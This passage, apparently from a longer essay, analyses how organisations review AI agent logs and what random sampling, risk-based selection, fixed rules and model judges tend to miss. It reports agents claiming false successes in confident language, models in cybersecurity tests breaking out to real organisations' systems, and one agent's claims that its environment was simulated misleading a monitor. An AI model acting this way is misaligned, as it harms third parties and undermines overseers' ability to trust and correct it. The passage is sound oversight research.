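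The reply is less convincing for the dangerous commands. Reading a request takes perhaps six seconds, or 10 cents of the same developer's time. If a bad command would cost $10,000 and a careful reader would catch 90% of them, reading every request is worthwhile if at least one in 90,000 is dangerous. That assumes people can keep reading carefully, and the fall from 17% to 5% suggests they can't. Asking only about actions that could do real damage would make each request easier to take seriously.

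People may also be poor at choosing how much to check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. The best strategy in the model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but in earlier experimental data, people using consistently reliable automation followed a worse strategy.

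Reviewers also need a realistic idea of *p* and *d* to decide rationally. Someone who skips a check because it isn't worth the time should still recognise that the work might be wrong. Most participants who missed a silent defect were instead confident that their code met all the requirements. They had usually spent time on checks, but in more than half of the missed cases those checks were generic, with a *d* close to zero for the fault in question. By the formula, such a check is worth running only if the possible loss is enormous, while a single test that includes a refund could be very valuable.

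## Reviewing more logs than people can read

Knowing which test would expose a fault helps only with the runs that someone reviews. An organisation with thousands of agents produces far more logs than its staff can read. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with software-engineering expertise marked every error in a set of agent traces, and each trace took 30 to 40 minutes. At that pace, one person working full time would need about 40 years to read 141,000 logs, roughly the number Anthropic searched in one investigation in July 2026.

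People therefore read a selection of the logs, or have software read them first:

| Method | Runs reviewed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An equal share of every kind of run | Rare errors |
| Risk-based selection | Runs that could do the most harm or seem likeliest to be wrong | Errors in runs that look safe |
| Fixed rules | Runs that match a pattern someone wrote down | Failures nobody anticipated |
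| Model-based review | Every run, or every run that a rule flags | Errors that the agent describes convincingly |

Organisations can combine these methods. For example, a rule can pick out runs for a model to read, and the model can pass the most worrying ones to a person.

### A rough estimate of the errors caught

Reviewers catch an error only if they read that run, the log contains evidence of the error, and they notice it. This gives a rough estimate:

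share caught = share reviewed × share with evidence in the log × share detected on review

Suppose reviewers read 10% of runs, and 80% of errors leave evidence in the log. Suppose also that reviewers catch 39% to 65% of the errors that leave evidence, the range across the three summary displays in the second Microsoft study. Out of 1,000 wrong runs, they would read 100, of which 80 would contain evidence, and catch 31 to 52. That is 3.1% to 5.2% of all the wrong runs. If they read every run just as carefully, they would catch 31% to 52%.

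The 10% and 80% are assumptions, but Wang and colleagues measured a figure that can be compared with the 80%. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, their model annotator found evidence against the error before the run failed. Replacing 80% with 72% lowers the estimate for a 10% sample to between 2.8% and 4.7%. Even 72% may be too high for ordinary review, because the annotator reviewed runs already known to have failed. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, none of the agents acted on it.

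Multiplying the three shares assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. The detection rates come from all the wrong answers in the experiment, perhaps including some that left no evidence in the trace. If so, multiplying by 80% accounts for missing evidence twice, and the figure for a 10% sample could be as high as 6.5%. But people who read ten times as many logs would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in them.

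The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the share of wrong runs they read. If they choose runs at random, this matches the share of all runs they read, but targeted selection can raise or lower it. If a good filter puts half of the wrong runs into the 10% that reviewers read, they catch 16% to 26% of errors. If a bad filter puts only 5% of the wrong runs there, they catch 1.6% to 2.6%, which is worse than choosing at random.

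### Random sampling

Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors but a good way to estimate how common they are. If reviewers find errors in 6 of 200 randomly chosen runs, or 3%, and they usually notice about half of the errors, the true rate is probably around 6%. The other methods can't provide this estimate by themselves, because the runs they select differ from the rest.

A random sample is likely to miss rare failures. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs, and in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A random 10% sample, or about 14,000 runs, would have had a 53% chance of missing all six, and a 1% sample would have had a 94% chance.

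Sampling some runs from every test environment can improve these odds when failures share a cause. All six runs took place in environments from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so a reviewer might have noticed the open connection even in a run where nothing had gone wrong.

### Choosing runs by risk

Reviewers can catch more errors in the same time by reading the runs that are most likely to be wrong. One signal that is easy to collect is the agent's own confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal with 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. Each agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. Under the review policy, answers above a confidence threshold are accepted unread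 and a clinician reviews the rest.

Let *c* be the share of answers that go through unread, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time, clinicians review 30% of its answers, and 90% of reviewed cases end up right. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the unreviewed answers are also 72.5% right, and *R* is 77.8%. If the agent tends to be more confident when it is right, and 80% of the unreviewed answers are right, *R* rises to 83%. If it tends to be more confident when it is wrong, and only 70% of the unreviewed answers are right, *R* is 76%.

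This explains how two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In the study, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

Raising reliability from 72.5% to a 76% target requires reviewing about 30% of cases, which seems like a lot for a small gain. Part of that review is needed for statistical certainty. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches 76%, so the estimated reliability has to be higher than that.

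The amount of review also depends on how often clinicians are assumed to get the reviewed cases right. Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting the lowest success rate at which the policy would still qualify. That figure would be useful to a company whose reviewers read only traces, since they may miss many errors that a clinician with the full patient record would catch. Reviewers may also succeed less often when the agent sends them only its hardest cases.

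When reviewers select logs by confidence, wrong answers stated with high confidence go unread. A company can instead select by consequences, for example by reviewing every payment above $1,000 and every deletion. This catches some confident errors where they would do the most harm, but it misses small ones that add up, such as overcharging 5,000 customers by $3 each.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is an ordinary program that searches each log for a pattern. One example is the check described earlier, which finds the files an agent should have read but didn't open. Another is a search for repeated clicks on an unchanged page. Such programs can check every run with little computation and give the same result each time for the same log.

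A rule can also be more accurate than a model for some narrow questions. Advani used a rule to sort failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. The rule's labels matched human judgement on 91.5% of a sample, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5, which had the same runs and definitions.

A rule catches only the kinds of faults its author thought of. For example, a rule that flags any run where the agent reports a payment but the log contains no payment call will miss a payment to the wrong account. Rules can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a software update renames the field that contains the tool's name, a rule that searches that field will find no matches, which looks the same as having no problems. Regularly running each rule on a log with a known fault would reveal this.

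### Early results for models as log readers

A model can look for problems that are hard to describe as a pattern, but early results were poor. *TRAIL* tested eight models on finding and categorizing 841 errors that annotators had marked in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that required both the location and the category to be correct. It scored 18% on traces from research questions and 5% on traces from coding tasks. The coding traces were too long for three of the models to process, and scores generally fell as traces got longer.

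These models date from the first half of 2025, so the 11% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The test was also more demanding than most reviews. About 42% of the marked errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow an instruction, such as printing more text than the prompt allowed. A company checking whether an agent deleted a database doesn't need a complete list of these errors.

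### A worked example of model-based review

Later models do better with a narrower question. Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the review is for. Someone searching for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, which are quick to check, but can't afford to miss a case. Someone measuring how often agents take shortcuts needs to keep both kinds of mistake low.
2. Check that the logs contain what the question requires, such as the rules the agent was given.
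3. Write a rubric, which is a set of explicit conditions for the reader to apply. Start with a broad question, read some logs, and narrow it down. Then compare the model's labels with human labels, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the rubric.
4. Compare the labels with the outcomes. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, the cheating does little to inflate their success rate.

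They applied this method to τ-bench Airline, a predecessor of the customer-service tests that Advani used, to find out whether agents were failing because the tasks were faulty. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse. They then used the rubric to check whether the agent had followed the airline's policy, whether it had done what the customer wanted, and whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database. They counted a task as faulty only if the agent had behaved properly and a problem with the test best explained the failure.

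The researchers checked all 50 tasks by hand and judged 25 to be faulty. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five.

The agents reliably completed about ten tasks on average in both cases, 10.4 of 50 (20.8%) and 10 of 25 (40.0%). The percentage doubled because the smaller set excludes the faulty tasks, which the agents almost never passed. Automatic checks can be wrong too, and anyone who reviewed every run that failed this test would have spent much of their time on agents that had done nothing wrong.

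The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study also compared the hand check with the verdicts of two models and with an earlier check by a team at Amazon:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Also faulty by the hand check (of 25) | Other tasks flagged |
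|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks, though they raised more false alarms than the Amazon team did. These results are probably better than a company could expect in ordinary use, because the models had the answer key, which doesn't exist for most real work. The researchers also did their hand check after the models' first pass, which may have influenced their verdicts.

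False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. Suppose it reviewed 1,000 runs, 20 of them faulty, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. It would find 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 350 sound runs. Someone would then have to read the logs of about 370 flagged runs, only about one in twenty of which would be faulty.

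### Model judges and confident language

One objection is that the model reading the logs also needs checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, but Advani's results show that the search can still be hard.

Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification.

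The judges seem to have treated confident closing language as proof of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what the agent had done. Hiding the agent's final message improved four of the five judges only slightly, so the closing words can't fully explain the judges' errors. The best score was Sonnet 4.5's 0.64 without the final message, up from 0.58 with it.

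The best score of 0.54 on the AppWorld tasks, which Advani reports as further evidence against model judges, is weaker evidence than it seems. The test compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, so every run had failed. A judge that correctly marked them all as failures could also have scored about 0.5.

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. It learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. At the same flag rate, the best model judge caught 13% of the false successes.

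The 72% and the 13% are not directly comparable because the two tests used different mixes of runs. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could find only about 22% of the false successes.

The program still looks clearly better. Half of the runs it flagged were false successes, about seven times their share of all runs. Of the runs the judge flagged, 58% were false successes, hardly more than the 45% expected from flagging at random.

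In the earlier estimate, reviewers who read 10% of the logs catch 3.1–5.2% of the wrong runs. If a filter chose that 10% so that it included 72% of the wrong runs, they would catch 22–37%, assuming the errors it selects are as easy to detect as any others.

However, the program depends heavily on familiar vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. A related program recovered to around 0.8 after learning from 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind of run from the new domain, so people must read and label some logs before relying on it. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both the programs and the judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

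### Anthropic's transcript scans

Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 turned up evidence that had gone unnoticed for months. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models that were supposed to attack simulated targets had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems.

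Anthropic started the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the activity themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped.

The July search also missed a batch of transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for tests with possible internet access because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found more tests with internet access, one of which was a fourth incident, from January. In the earlier estimate, the share reviewed for the missed batch would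 be zero, no matter how carefully anyone read the other transcripts.

According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the January run ended only when the model used up its computing budget. Nobody found the incident in the transcript until about seven months later.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but it can't show how many unknown cases the scan missed, because Claude didn't review transcripts that contained none of the expected signs.

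Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions even later, on 9 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. These were less serious and included a false submission to a police website.

| Event | Date of the run | Date of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July |
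| Fourth incident | January 2026 | August |
| False submission to a police website | 18 July 2026 | Late September, according to the White House |

The Philadelphia police, who heard about the submission in October, called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Submitting a web form is an ordinary action for an agent, so a search for break-ins could easily miss it.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

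Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring models would have caught the three incidents from July. The monitors that read transcripts after a run would have caught two. They would have missed the one Anthropic considers most serious, because the agent had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch such behaviour reliably, though it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

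According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. This account is second-hand, but it fits Advani's finding that a model can too easily accept another model's description of events. The reasoning can also contain useful leads, so a company could run the monitor both with and without it and have a person review the runs where the verdicts differ.

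Human readers had a similar problem. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. To test those statements, it restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. In tests of the most serious incident, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence that the situation was real became unambiguous. Finding the right transcripts had taken about a day, and interpreting them took much longer.

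### Checking the runs that nobody flagged

To learn what a filter misses, someone has to read runs that it did not select. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs and enough time to review 1,000. It could review the 900 runs that its filter flagged and a random sample of 100 from the other 9,100. If reviewers find one error in that sample, the best estimate is 91 errors among the unflagged runs, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to about 500. If they find none, there could still be more than 250. These figures also exclude errors that the reviewers miss.

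A sample of 100 can therefore show that a filter is failing badly, but not that it is working well. Companies with more at stake would need a larger sample, or could combine the results from several months if the agents and the filter stay the same.

The sample also has to come from a complete list of runs. A random sample of Anthropic's original 141,000 transcripts could not have included the batch its search had left out. Reviewers can catch such a gap by comparing the number of logs available for review with a separate count, such as the number of runs the harness started or the model usage the provider billed.
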